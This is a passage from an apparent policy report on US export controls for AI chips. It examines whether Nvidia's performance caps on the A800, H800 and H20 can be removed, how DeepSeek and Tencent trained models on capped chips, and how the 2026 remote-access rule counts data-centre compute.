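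Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that customers could move smuggled chips elsewhere before a scheduled audit, and she would prefer random inspections. The quoted wording does not seem to rule them out, so the department could probably require them without a change to the bill.

The option chosen would determine whether the Act put a key in the chip. To answer a location request convincingly, a chip has to prove its identity, which normally takes a private key. Alternatively, an inspector can read a serial number or a company can sign a statement. Neither method requires a secret in the hardware, so the department could satisfy the Act without creating anything that resembled key escrow. Both have weaknesses, since inspectors need access to private data centres and a dishonest company can lie.

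The SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing from the company in writing, but his account is plausible. Nvidia's published objections are that built-in controls are dangerous and would lose customers' trust, and a company can reasonably object on those grounds to something it knows how to build.

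By July 2026, members of Congress were trying to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal wrote the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills, and that Congress would probably release the text within days. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package.

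### What precision requires

A fixed cap needs no key because it slows every buyer equally, so no buyer has to prove they were approved. An adjustable cap that lets a hospital's chip run faster requires evidence that somebody has approved the hospital, and a smuggler must not be able to forge it. In practice, that evidence is a digital signature, and somebody has to guard the private key that produces it.

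The table compares the designs by what they can distinguish and what they need in return.

| | What it can distinguish | Secret it relies on | Contact after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Nothing | None | None |
| Cluster size limit (BIS example) | Small clusters from large ones | Private key in each chip | None |
| Computing allowance | Approved customers from others | Authority's signing key | Licence renewals |
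| Guarantee processor | Permitted computations from others | Keys that authorise new rules | Rule updates |
| On-site inspection | Chips at the approved site from missing ones | None | Visits by inspectors |

A government can also be selective without putting a key in the chip by deciding before the sale, as it does with an ordinary export licence. But a licence cannot stop an approved customer from secretly reselling the chip, and it depends on officials' judgement. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that uneven licensing can favour some companies over competitors, and that firms learned what BIS would approve only through rumours and market research. It asked for a public register of approvals. A published threshold avoids much of this problem because every company can read the same number.

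Of the designs that would add a key, a limit on cluster size seems the least objectionable. A hospital could get fast chips without identifying itself, and no authority would hold a master key to them or be able to switch them off. But the limit's success would depend on how well each chip protected its private key and whether developers could train large models over very slow connections.

### The facts in dispute

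Some of the disagreement about caps is over values, such as how much a government may inconvenience a hospital to slow an army, but much of it is over facts, such as whether owners can undo a cap. If they can, lowering the cap achieves little. Adjustable chips might fail in the same way, because their owners would have the same physical access and at least as much to gain.

People also disagree about how well many slow chips can replace a few fast ones. The better they can, the stronger the Berkeley researchers' criticism becomes, and the more sense it makes to limit the size of clusters instead of the speed of each chip. A lower threshold would help if Chinese developers mostly buy legal chips just below the current one. If they mostly rely on smuggled chips, inspections or location checks would do more, because BIS could lower the threshold repeatedly without affecting them.

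Fixed caps and adjustable chips both need a threshold that stays useful as technology changes, since even a system of guarantee processors would need a rule about which chips must have one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes technical thresholds as always imperfect but feasible, and recommends that governments monitor and renegotiate them.

The chip industry's case for narrower limits depends mostly on whether American restrictions lead Chinese manufacturers to invest more. If the restrictions make that investment profitable, each lowering of the threshold brings forward the day when Chinese customers no longer need American chips, capped or uncapped. If the manufacturers would have invested just as heavily anyway, a lower threshold reduces Nvidia's sales but does not create a competitor.

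## Can a cap be removed after sale?

Whether an owner can undo a performance cap depends mostly on how the maker imposed it. A maker can leave circuits out of a chip, disable them permanently at the factory, omit connections around the chip, or restrict the chip through software. Published accounts of the A800, H800 and H20 do not establish which of these methods Nvidia used.

### Four ways to make a slower version

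The most permanent way to cap a chip is to leave circuits out of its design. Nvidia groups a chip's cores into blocks, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that each block of the A100's die has 32 cores for 64-bit arithmetic, while each block of a related die has two. Nobody, including Nvidia, can switch on the other 30 in the related die, because they were never built. But every version made this way needs its own expensive design. Nvidia evidently did not do this for the A800 and H800, which contain essentially the same silicon as the A100 and H100.

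A maker can produce several versions of a chip from one design by using fuses, microscopic elements that the factory can alter only once and that each record a single yes or no. When the chip starts, it reads its fuses and keeps the marked circuits switched off. To restore those circuits, an owner would have to rework the inside of each chip in the cluster without destroying it. Nvidia could not restore them with an update either. Some of the circuits might not work even if restored, since makers also use fuses to disable defective cores.

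This permanence depends on what reads the fuse. If fixed circuitry reads it, the restriction needs no key. If firmware reads it and decides what to switch off, different firmware could ignore the fuse.

A chipmaker can also cap performance by omitting parts or connections outside the silicon. The RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card for China, has the same die as the unrestricted RTX 5090 but fewer memory chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*, Nvidia has also seemingly disabled some memory channels. A skilled repair shop can sometimes solder missing parts onto a circuit board without anyone's permission, but the new parts are useless if fuses or firmware keep their channels off. Adding missing memory would also be much harder on a chip like the H20, whose memory sits in the same package as the processor.

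The cheapest way to cap a chip is to restrict a fully capable one through its firmware or its driver, the program a computer uses to operate the chip. To stop owners from installing different software, the maker signs its own, and the device rejects anything without a valid signature. To remove the cap, an owner then needs the maker's private key, a flaw in the signature check, or a signed version that lacks the cap. The maker can remove the cap at any time by signing such a version.

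A maker can combine these methods. TechPowerUp reported that the RTX 4090D, an earlier gaming card for China, had 114 active blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128. It also passed on a report that Nvidia would restrict overclocking (running a chip faster than its rated speed) to stop owners from recovering the lost AI performance.

### Why signed firmware is not keyless

Whoever holds the signing key can remove a cap that depends on signed firmware. Such a cap is therefore not keyless, and it is in effect adjustable even if the maker never intends to adjust it.

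If signed firmware can remove a cap, that weakens the argument that caps avoid the objections to escrow. A thief who obtained the signing key could write firmware that removed the cap, disabled the chip or interfered with the owner's work. The chip would accept this firmware as genuine, although the thief would still need a way to install it. Cryptographers feared this kind of concentrated risk from escrow, and a chip that is simply slow does not create it.

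Makers also sign firmware for uncapped chips, so a signing key could leak even without a cap. But the signing is largely meant to keep out malicious code, so the owner of an uncapped chip such as Nvidia's H100 is safer if the key stays secret. A firmware cap would give more people a reason to want the key, because owners of capped chips might use it to remove the cap.

If caps could be changed after sale, governments could also ask for changes. Washington might press Nvidia to tighten the caps on chips already in China, though owners could refuse to install the update. They would be much more willing to install an update that loosened the caps.

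### What is known about the export variants

Nvidia did not explain what would stop customers from reprogramming the A800 to exceed the export limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that the company had used a lock like the one it had put on gaming cards to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia also declined to disclose the exact differences between the H800 and the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China*. The article put the H800's interconnect bandwidth at around 300 gigabytes per second, while DeepSeek's engineers, who used the chip, later reported 400.

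Nvidia probably limited the bandwidth of the A800 and H800 by turning off whole interconnect links instead of slowing all of them. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each and the H100 has 18, while the A800 and H800 both run at 400 gigabytes per second, the speed of eight links. But a link could be off because of a fuse, a missing connection or a firmware setting, and the speed would be the same in each case.

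The 2022 export rule's wording about programmable chips gave Nvidia a reason to avoid a cap that customers could reprogram. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) did not specify who had to be able to program the chip. A strict reader might count programming by Nvidia, which would rule out a cap in signed firmware, while a lenient one might count only programming by the customer. BIS replaced the paragraph containing this wording in 2023, before Nvidia released the H20, so the wording is evidence only about the two earlier chips.

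Nvidia never disclosed the H20's core count, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* reported that a benchmark result showed 78 of the die's 144 blocks active. The H100 has 132 active blocks. The table compares these counts with the chips' published speeds, including the H100's 32-bit speed from Nvidia's data sheet.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
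| Active blocks | 132 | 78 | 59% |
| General 32-bit operations per second (trillions) | 67 | 44 | 66% |
| 16-bit matrix operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 | 15% |

General arithmetic fell roughly in line with the number of active blocks, but matrix arithmetic, which AI models depend on, fell much further. If the missing blocks were the only restriction and the clock speeds were similar, the H20 would perform about 584 trillion matrix operations per second. Something else must slow matrix arithmetic in the remaining blocks by a factor of nearly four.

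The missing blocks are probably fused off, since chipmakers commonly disable defective cores that way. An anonymous commenter on the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well* said they were, and that new firmware could not restore them. The claim is plausible, but the commenter gave no proof.

The mechanism behind the further cut in matrix speed is undocumented, and it matters more. If Nvidia set the limit with fuses read by fixed circuitry, neither the company nor the owner can practically reverse the cut. If Nvidia used firmware, someone with the signing key might raise the chip's TPP from 2,368 to about 9,350 without re-enabling the disabled blocks. That is nearly twice the 4,800 at which a chip needs a full licence.

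Nvidia made the RTX 5090D, the first Chinese version of its RTX 5090 gaming card, slower at AI calculations without disabling any blocks. Tom's Hardware lists 170 blocks for both cards. Before the Chinese card's release, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* predicted that Nvidia would impose the limit through software. Nasir's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reported that the company had not explained how the card met the export rules. The card shows that Nvidia can slow AI work without disabling blocks, but it doesn't show how Nvidia slowed the H20.

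Nvidia's unsold H20s are indirect evidence that at least part of the chip's cap is permanent. After Washington blocked sales in April 2025, Nvidia was left with inventory that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "cannot be sold or repurposed" (Fortune, 2025). If a firmware update could have turned those chips into something close to H100s, the company would have had a strong incentive to sell them elsewhere.

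There are other possible explanations. The $4.5 billion charge covered purchase obligations as well as inventory, according to VectorShift's account of the earnings call. Converted chips would also have needed fresh testing, and might have competed with Nvidia's newer products. Nvidia did "reuse certain materials", but that phrase could refer to components it had not yet assembled.

DeepSeek's behaviour also suggests that the H800's cap is hard to remove. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the company reportedly used various optimisation techniques to compensate for the chip's limited bandwidth. Engineers that skilled would probably have restored the missing bandwidth instead if they had known a cheap way to do so. This is weak evidence, because a company that did unlock its chips would have good reason to keep quiet.

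### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's best-documented software cap was on gaming cards. In 2021 the company added a limiter to deter people from buying the cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then rewarded people for doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations. Demand from miners had contributed to a worldwide shortage of graphics cards. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* explains that the limiter slowed a card whenever the driver detected Ethereum mining.

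Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining first appeared on the RTX 3060. Nvidia told journalists that it was "not just a driver thing". According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limiter required a secure handshake between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware. HWCooling adds that the firmware on limited cards accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature.

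The protection failed in March 2021, within weeks of the card's release. Nvidia had produced a test driver for developers, and Microsoft distributed it to people testing early versions of Windows. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that owners who installed it could mine at full speed. A company spokesperson told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

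The card accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia, whose engineers had kept a version without the limit for their own work. No one had stolen a key or defeated the handshake. Any maker that caps a chip in software has a similar reason to keep an uncapped version for testing, and one mistaken release can give customers access to it.

### The 2022 breach

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and threatened to publish confidential data. One of its demands was that Nvidia release an update removing the mining limiter. When this failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limiter for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, describes the threat and the offer but names Nvidia only in its footnotes. The board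 could not establish whether anyone paid, and the offer does not prove that the workaround worked.

Lapsus$ said it had taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia, and it released about 150 gigabytes. The release included two code-signing certificates, which identify a program as the work of a particular company. Other criminals then used them to sign malicious software, and Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reported that the signatures let it get past some of Windows' defences. This put Windows users at risk, though they had no part in the dispute over mining. The keys for Nvidia's chip firmware are separate, and the theft of the certificates is not evidence that Lapsus$ obtained those keys too.

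The intruders belonged to a small group, not a foreign intelligence service. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted eight to ten known members in April 2022, and some of the people behind the attacks it studied were teenagers. A way to unlock the H20 would be worth far more than a way to unlock gaming cards. Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 revenue in one quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift. A government might want the key even more than a criminal would.

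However, the mining limiter is a poor guide to the strength of fused caps. It had to slow mining without slowing games, so Nvidia had to keep the whole chip working and use software to detect mining. An export cap does not need to detect a particular kind of calculation, so Nvidia can build it into fuses. A mistaken driver release would not reconnect a circuit disabled by those fuses.

### What would settle the question

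Nvidia could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how it imposes each part of the H20's cap and which component enforces it. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips to see whether fuses control the relevant circuits directly or firmware can override the fuses.

A practical test would be to ask Nvidia to restore some of those chips to a higher speed using all its keys and internal tools. If it succeeded, that would show the cap was not keyless. Failure would be less conclusive, because the company would have an obvious interest in failing. The inspectors would then still need the design documents.

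Evidence that Nvidia cannot lift a cap after sale would be useful to both BIS and the Chinese regulator, although they have opposite aims. It would give BIS more confidence that owners cannot lift the cap either, and it would show the Chinese regulator that the cap itself gives Nvidia no continuing control over the chip.

A single H20 that performed well above 148 trillion matrix operations per second in an independent test would prove that somebody can remove the cap, and would be the clearest evidence available without Nvidia's cooperation. Even a large number of chips running at the normal speed would show only that their owners had not removed it.

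## Can many capped chips do the work of uncapped ones?

An owner who can't remove a cap can buy more chips instead. This works well for answering users' questions, because the questions are independent and can go to different groups of chips. Training is harder to divide because the chips all work on one model and have to keep exchanging results, so slow arithmetic or slow links can delay the whole cluster. Chinese companies have trained large models on the H800, which has fast arithmetic and slow links, and on the H20, which has slow arithmetic and fast links.

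### How developers split a training run

A leading model is too large for one chip. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. They would occupy 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, while an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. During training the chips also have to store the corrections to the weights and many intermediate results. Developers therefore divide the model as well as the data, usually by combining several of these methods:

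| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and a share of the data | Corrections to the weights | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few complete layers | Results passing from one group of layers to the next | Once per small batch of data |
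| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | Tokens on their way to and from the experts | Before and after each expert layer |

Tensor parallelism depends most on fast links. It splits every multiplication across several chips, which must combine their results before any of them can start the next layer. Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication, but the chips with the later layers sit idle at the start of a step until the earlier layers' output reaches them. Expert parallelism suits models that send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. A token's experts may be on any chip, so the chips all exchange data with one another at once.

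The eight chips in each of DeepSeek's servers communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. Chips in different servers communicate through network cards, which give each chip only 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. Nvidia's cap slowed the H800's NVLink but not the network cards.

In an illustrative case, eight chips in one server use data parallelism, and each has 10 gigabytes of gradients, the numbers used to correct the model's weights. To add their gradients together, the chips form a ring and each divides its gradients into eight pieces of 1.25 gigabytes. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version and passes on the sum. After seven transfers, every chip holds the complete total for one piece, and seven more transfers give every chip all the totals. Each chip has then sent 14 pieces, or 17.5 gigabytes. In general, if each of *N* chips has *G* gigabytes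 of gradients, each sends 2*G*(*N* − 1)/*N* gigabytes.

The H100's interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second counts both directions, so the chip can send 450 gigabytes per second and completes the exchange in 39 milliseconds. The H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second and takes 88 milliseconds. If each step also needs 200 milliseconds of computing, and the chips can't compute and communicate at once, a step takes 239 milliseconds on H100s and 288 on H800s, which is about 20 per cent longer.

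In practice the chips can often calculate and communicate at the same time. They work out the gradients one layer at a time, starting from the last layer, and can send the finished ones while they calculate the rest. If the whole exchange fits inside the 200 milliseconds of computing, both kinds of chip finish the step in 200 milliseconds and the cap causes no delay. A developer with H800s therefore has a strong incentive to arrange the work this way.

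### DeepSeek-V3 on the H800

DeepSeek (2024) trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. The main stage, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours. The company valued the computing at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out its earlier research and trial runs, so a competitor starting from nothing would have needed considerably more. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

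DeepSeek-V3 saves arithmetic by using only some of its weights for each token. In each expert layer, a token goes to eight of 256 experts and to one more that every token shares, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are used for any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that training takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

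The experts also create a lot of traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers and found that communication would take roughly as long as computation. If the chips had not done both at once, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this by using a scheduling method called DualPipe. It pairs a small batch of data moving forward through the model with another moving backward, the stage when the chips work out corrections. While a chip calculates for one batch, it exchanges data for the other. DeepSeek reported that nearly all the communication between experts overlapped with calculation in this way. Each chip must keep two copies of its part of the model, but this took only modest extra memory because the experts were spread across so many chips.

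DeepSeek also designed the model around its network. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, a chip would have to send the token over the slow network cards eight times, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The chip sends one copy to each server, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside. Chips send tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halves the traffic compared with 16-bit numbers.

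*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes two further decisions to the slower NVLink. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient at the reduced bandwidth, and it put eight fast network cards in each server to compensate. Its engineers achieved about 160 of NVLink's 200 gigabytes per second in each direction.

These workarounds used some of the chips' computing power. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each H800's processing blocks to moving data. If the H800 has the same 132 active blocks as the H100, up to about 15 per cent of them were unavailable for other work. The engineers recommended that future chips have separate hardware for moving data.

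### How much DeepSeek's success proves

DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that the H800's interconnect cap did not prevent a skilled company from training a leading model. It supports BIS's 2023 decision to stop relying on that cap. But nobody has published a training run of the same model on H100s, so the time DeepSeek lost to the cap is unknown.

The published figures show that the chips ran well below their peak. At 250 billion operations per token, the main stage took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives an average of 386 trillion operations per second for each H800. That is 39 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, or about 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is the better comparison because DeepSeek did most of the multiplications at 8 bits. Part of the shortfall may come from the slower NVLink, the blocks set aside for communication, the operations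 DeepSeek kept at higher precision and the time chips spend waiting for memory.

Many of the same techniques would have helped on H100s, so the export rules don't explain all of DeepSeek's engineering. An H100 server with the same network cards would also send data between servers at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. Its NVLink would be nine times as fast as its network cards, compared with four times in DeepSeek's servers, which makes keeping traffic inside each server even more useful. DualPipe and 8-bit arithmetic would also help on chips without a cap.

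Some of the work of getting around a cap also has to be done only once. DeepSeek spent scarce engineering time on its communication software but then released it, so other owners of H800s could use it for free. A cap that skilled programmers can work around will tend to lose its effect as they share their methods.

The experiment is very weak evidence about a cap on computing speed, because the H800 has the same computing speed as the H100. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had a combined TPP of 32.4 million, the same as 2,048 H100s. Matching that would take about 13,700 H20s.

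DeepSeek was also short of chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says the company's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Meta, Google and others were by then using clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. The controls may therefore have limited DeepSeek more by restricting how many chips it could get than by slowing the links between them.

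The slower NVLink seems to have mattered even less for running the finished model. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek uses groups of 32 H800s to process users' prompts and groups of 144 to generate the replies. Each chip in the larger groups generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second, divided among many users. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that the network cards would limit a single user's reply to 67 tokens per second even in ideal conditions. The same limit would apply to H100s connected in the same way. A newer Nvidia system that connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction could in theory reach about 1,200 tokens per second.

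### Tencent and the H20

The best-known example of training on H20s is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. It also uses experts, and about 52 billion of its weights take part in processing each token. *Whack-a-Chip* reports that the model outperformed other freely available models on several tests.

The Berkeley researchers examined the code that Tencent had published and worked out which chips could run it:

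1. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out those of its rival AMD.
2. It uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia chips have supported only since the A100's generation.
3. It lets chips in different servers exchange data without going through the servers' main processors, a feature that Nvidia restricts to its data centre products.

This leaves several possibilities, including the A100, H100 and H20, and the researchers acknowledge that the code alone can't distinguish between them. The identification of the H20 relies on a statement by Tencent in the notes accompanying the model.

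The statement is probably true. Tencent had been open about using restricted chips elsewhere, though it might have preferred to name one it could legally buy. The notes for an image generator it released in May 2024 mention A100s, and a paper from a team that had worked on a Tencent video game model describes experiments on eight H100s. The Berkeley researchers also found that no major cloud company, Chinese or American, was renting out H20s, which suggests that Tencent used its own.

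Even so, the example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, which refers to the "futility" of such controls. It shows that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but not that the cap had little effect, because the paper does not report how many H20s Tencent used, how long the training took or what it cost. Tencent might have needed several times as many chips as an American company would have, or much more time.

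*Whack-a-Chip* also understates the cap. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which would let a buyer replace an H100 with 1.3 H20s, and cites a Wccftech article whose headline puts the H20 28 per cent lower. But for the matrix arithmetic that dominates training, the H20's peak is only 15 per cent of the H100's.

The researchers make a better point about memory. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the usual H100, so each chip can hold more of the model. According to the paper, Tencent therefore didn't need gradient accumulation, in which a chip with too little memory processes its data in several smaller portions before updating the weights. Tencent also used software that divides the weights, gradients and related data among all the chips. The H20's fast links suit this approach, because each chip has to fetch the parts it lacks from the others.

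*Whack-a-Chip* also describes a failed restriction on clustering. Nvidia's drivers prevented RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, which made them less useful for large AI jobs. In June 2024 Tiny Corp., an American start-up, released modified drivers that removed the restriction. This weakens the assumption that buyers can't build useful clusters from gaming cards. It doesn't suggest that the H20's cap is removable, because the restriction on the RTX 4090 was not an export cap and Nvidia had imposed it entirely in software.

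### Replacing an H100 with H20s

By TPP, 6.7 H20s match one H100. Real training might require fewer, because chips rarely reach their peak speed and the H20 should spend less of its time waiting for data. Its arithmetic is slower than the H100's, but its memory and links are at least as fast. If the H20 achieved twice the H800's share of peak speed on a job like DeepSeek's, about 3.3 H20s would match one H800.

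Replacing one of DeepSeek's H800s in training would have taken at least 1.3 capped chips. A TPP below 2,400 means fewer than 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the H800s averaged 386 trillion, so even an H20 that always ran at its peak could not have replaced one. The figure of 6.7 is therefore a cautious estimate for training.

Larger clusters also send more data over the slow network cards. In the earlier example, eight H100s in one server needed 239 milliseconds per step without overlap. Seven servers of eight H20s have slightly more TPP in total, so they would finish the computing in about 191 milliseconds. Combining the gradients inside each server would take 39 milliseconds, as before. Each chip would then combine its eighth of the gradients with those of its counterparts in the other six servers, which would take another 43 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The step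 would last 273 milliseconds, 14 per cent longer than on the H100s, though with complete overlap the H20s would be no slower.

Developers can't compensate for the cap indefinitely by adding chips. As they add more, each chip receives a smaller share of the data in every training step, until it has too little to keep it busy. Developers can process more data per step, but beyond a certain point the extra data improves the model less.

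**Networking.** Using more chips also means connecting more chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates the cost of several network designs, and its figures put DeepSeek's own at about $4,400 per chip. At that rate, connecting 2,048 H100s would cost $9 million and connecting 13,700 H20s about $60 million. A conventional network with two layers of switches supports only 2,048 chips, so the H20s would need one with three layers, which would cost about $7,500 per chip, or roughly $100 million in total. DeepSeek's design avoids the third layer, so it is especially useful to someone who has to build a large cluster from slow chips.

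A capped chip doesn't save electricity in proportion to the speed it loses, because it still has to power its memory and links. To match the H100's efficiency at peak speed, each H20 would have to draw less than 15 per cent as much power. If it drew half as much, a cluster of H20s with the same peak speed as an H100 cluster would use 3.3 times the electricity for its chips alone. It would also need about 1,700 servers instead of 256, along with their main processors, fans and floor space. Buyers of uncapped chips also benefit from rising efficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their power consumption has doubled only about every 15 years.

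An H20 costs less than a faster chip, but probably not enough less to make up for its lower performance. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 per hour. At that rate, an H20 would have to rent for about 30 cents per hour to match the H800's price per unit of peak computing performance. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimates, buying enough H20s to match one Nvidia B300 would cost roughly five times as much as buying the B300.

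A larger cluster also has more frequent failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 H100s would have a failure every 21 hours, and a cluster of 13,700 H20s would have one every 3.2 hours. When a chip fails during training, the others usually have to stop, load a saved copy of the model and repeat the work since the last save. If each interruption took 20 minutes, the smaller cluster would lose under 2 per cent of its time and the larger one about 10 per cent. The failure rate here is invented, but at any rate the larger cluster would have nearly seven times as many failures, provided that H20s are as reliable as H100s.

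A large company could bear these costs for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Nvidia's H20 revenue from a single quarter of 2025 would have paid for 13,700 chips even at an implausibly high $300,000 each. The burden is much heavier at the scale of the largest American clusters. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, plus the electricity, buildings and engineers to run them. The computing cap therefore makes a large training run more expensive and slower to organise, but it does not set a maximum size.

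### Counting compute by the data centre

BIS added the performance density limit in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many small chips, but the limit still applies to each chip separately. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is instead based on the computing power that a data centre supplies.

Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips abroad because BIS concluded in 2009 that the export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

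The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence only if the exporter knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing to the restricted companies. These include companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or an embargoed country, even if their own headquarters are elsewhere. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the data centres as being in embargoed countries.

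Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS already used aggregate TPP in licence applications, where exporters calculate it by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to a copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile. Calculated that way, the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

DeepSeek's training cluster had 2.7 times the computing power of 758 H100s. A customer that rented 758 H100s could still complete DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months, if the chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did. A run ten times as large would take more than four years. A company that relies on a single data centre just below the threshold could therefore train a model that was among the best in 2024, but much larger ones would be impractical.

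An operator might try to stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. However, the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Training one model across five buildings requires connecting them, which is likely to make them count as one data center.

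The rule restricts inference less, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s in each of five unconnected data centres and serve different users from each. It is harder to predict how BIS would treat a customer that rented from several unrelated operators and used its own software to coordinate occasional exchanges between them, linking the computing even though the operators had not linked their facilities.

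H20s alone would not trigger the licence requirement, which covers chips in 3A090 (except separately sold memory), computers in the companion entry 4A090, and some related products. The H20's TPP and performance density put it outside 3A090. An operator in a third country could therefore offer a Chinese customer 5,068 H20s, which also add up to 12,000,000 TPP, or several times as many chips, without needing a licence under this provision.

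Mixed data centres are a more difficult case. If an operator already supplies a Chinese company with 5,000 H20s and then orders 100 H100s for the same customer, the total TPP passes 12,000,000 only if the H20s count. One could argue that they should, because every chip has a TPP and the customer benefits from all of them, but the argument against this is that BIS has limited the rule to listed products. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

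The rule needs no key or special circuit in the chip, but unlike a fixed cap, it requires operators to monitor who uses the chips and how. A data centre that already has the chips must obtain a licence when it starts supplying a significant amount of computing to a Chinese company, so operators have to find out who owns their customers and track how much computing each one receives. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so an operator who relies on the exemption also has to know something about what the customer is doing.

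BIS has tried other ways of limiting quantities. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let exporters send each customer up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per year under a licence exception for small orders, according to another Wiley client alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That is about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments within the United States.

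The November rule does not count H20s that a Chinese company buys and connects in its own data centre in China. BIS's separate supercomputer rules might cover some of these clusters. For the rest, the cap on each chip limits the owner only by making each additional unit of computing more expensive.

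## Can a published threshold keep up with what matters?

A cap raises the price of computing only if it limits something the buyer needs. BIS chooses what to limit when it writes a threshold, and that choice can become outdated. Ordinary products may exceed the threshold, so that officials end up licensing equipment anyone can buy. Users may also come to depend on a capability that BIS does not measure. The US limits on exported computers in the 1990s, the closest forerunner of the AI chip rules, had both problems.

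### Computer limits in the 1990s

The government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As GAO's *Export Controls* explained in 1998, the rating indicated a machine's raw speed, not its actual performance on a given task. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

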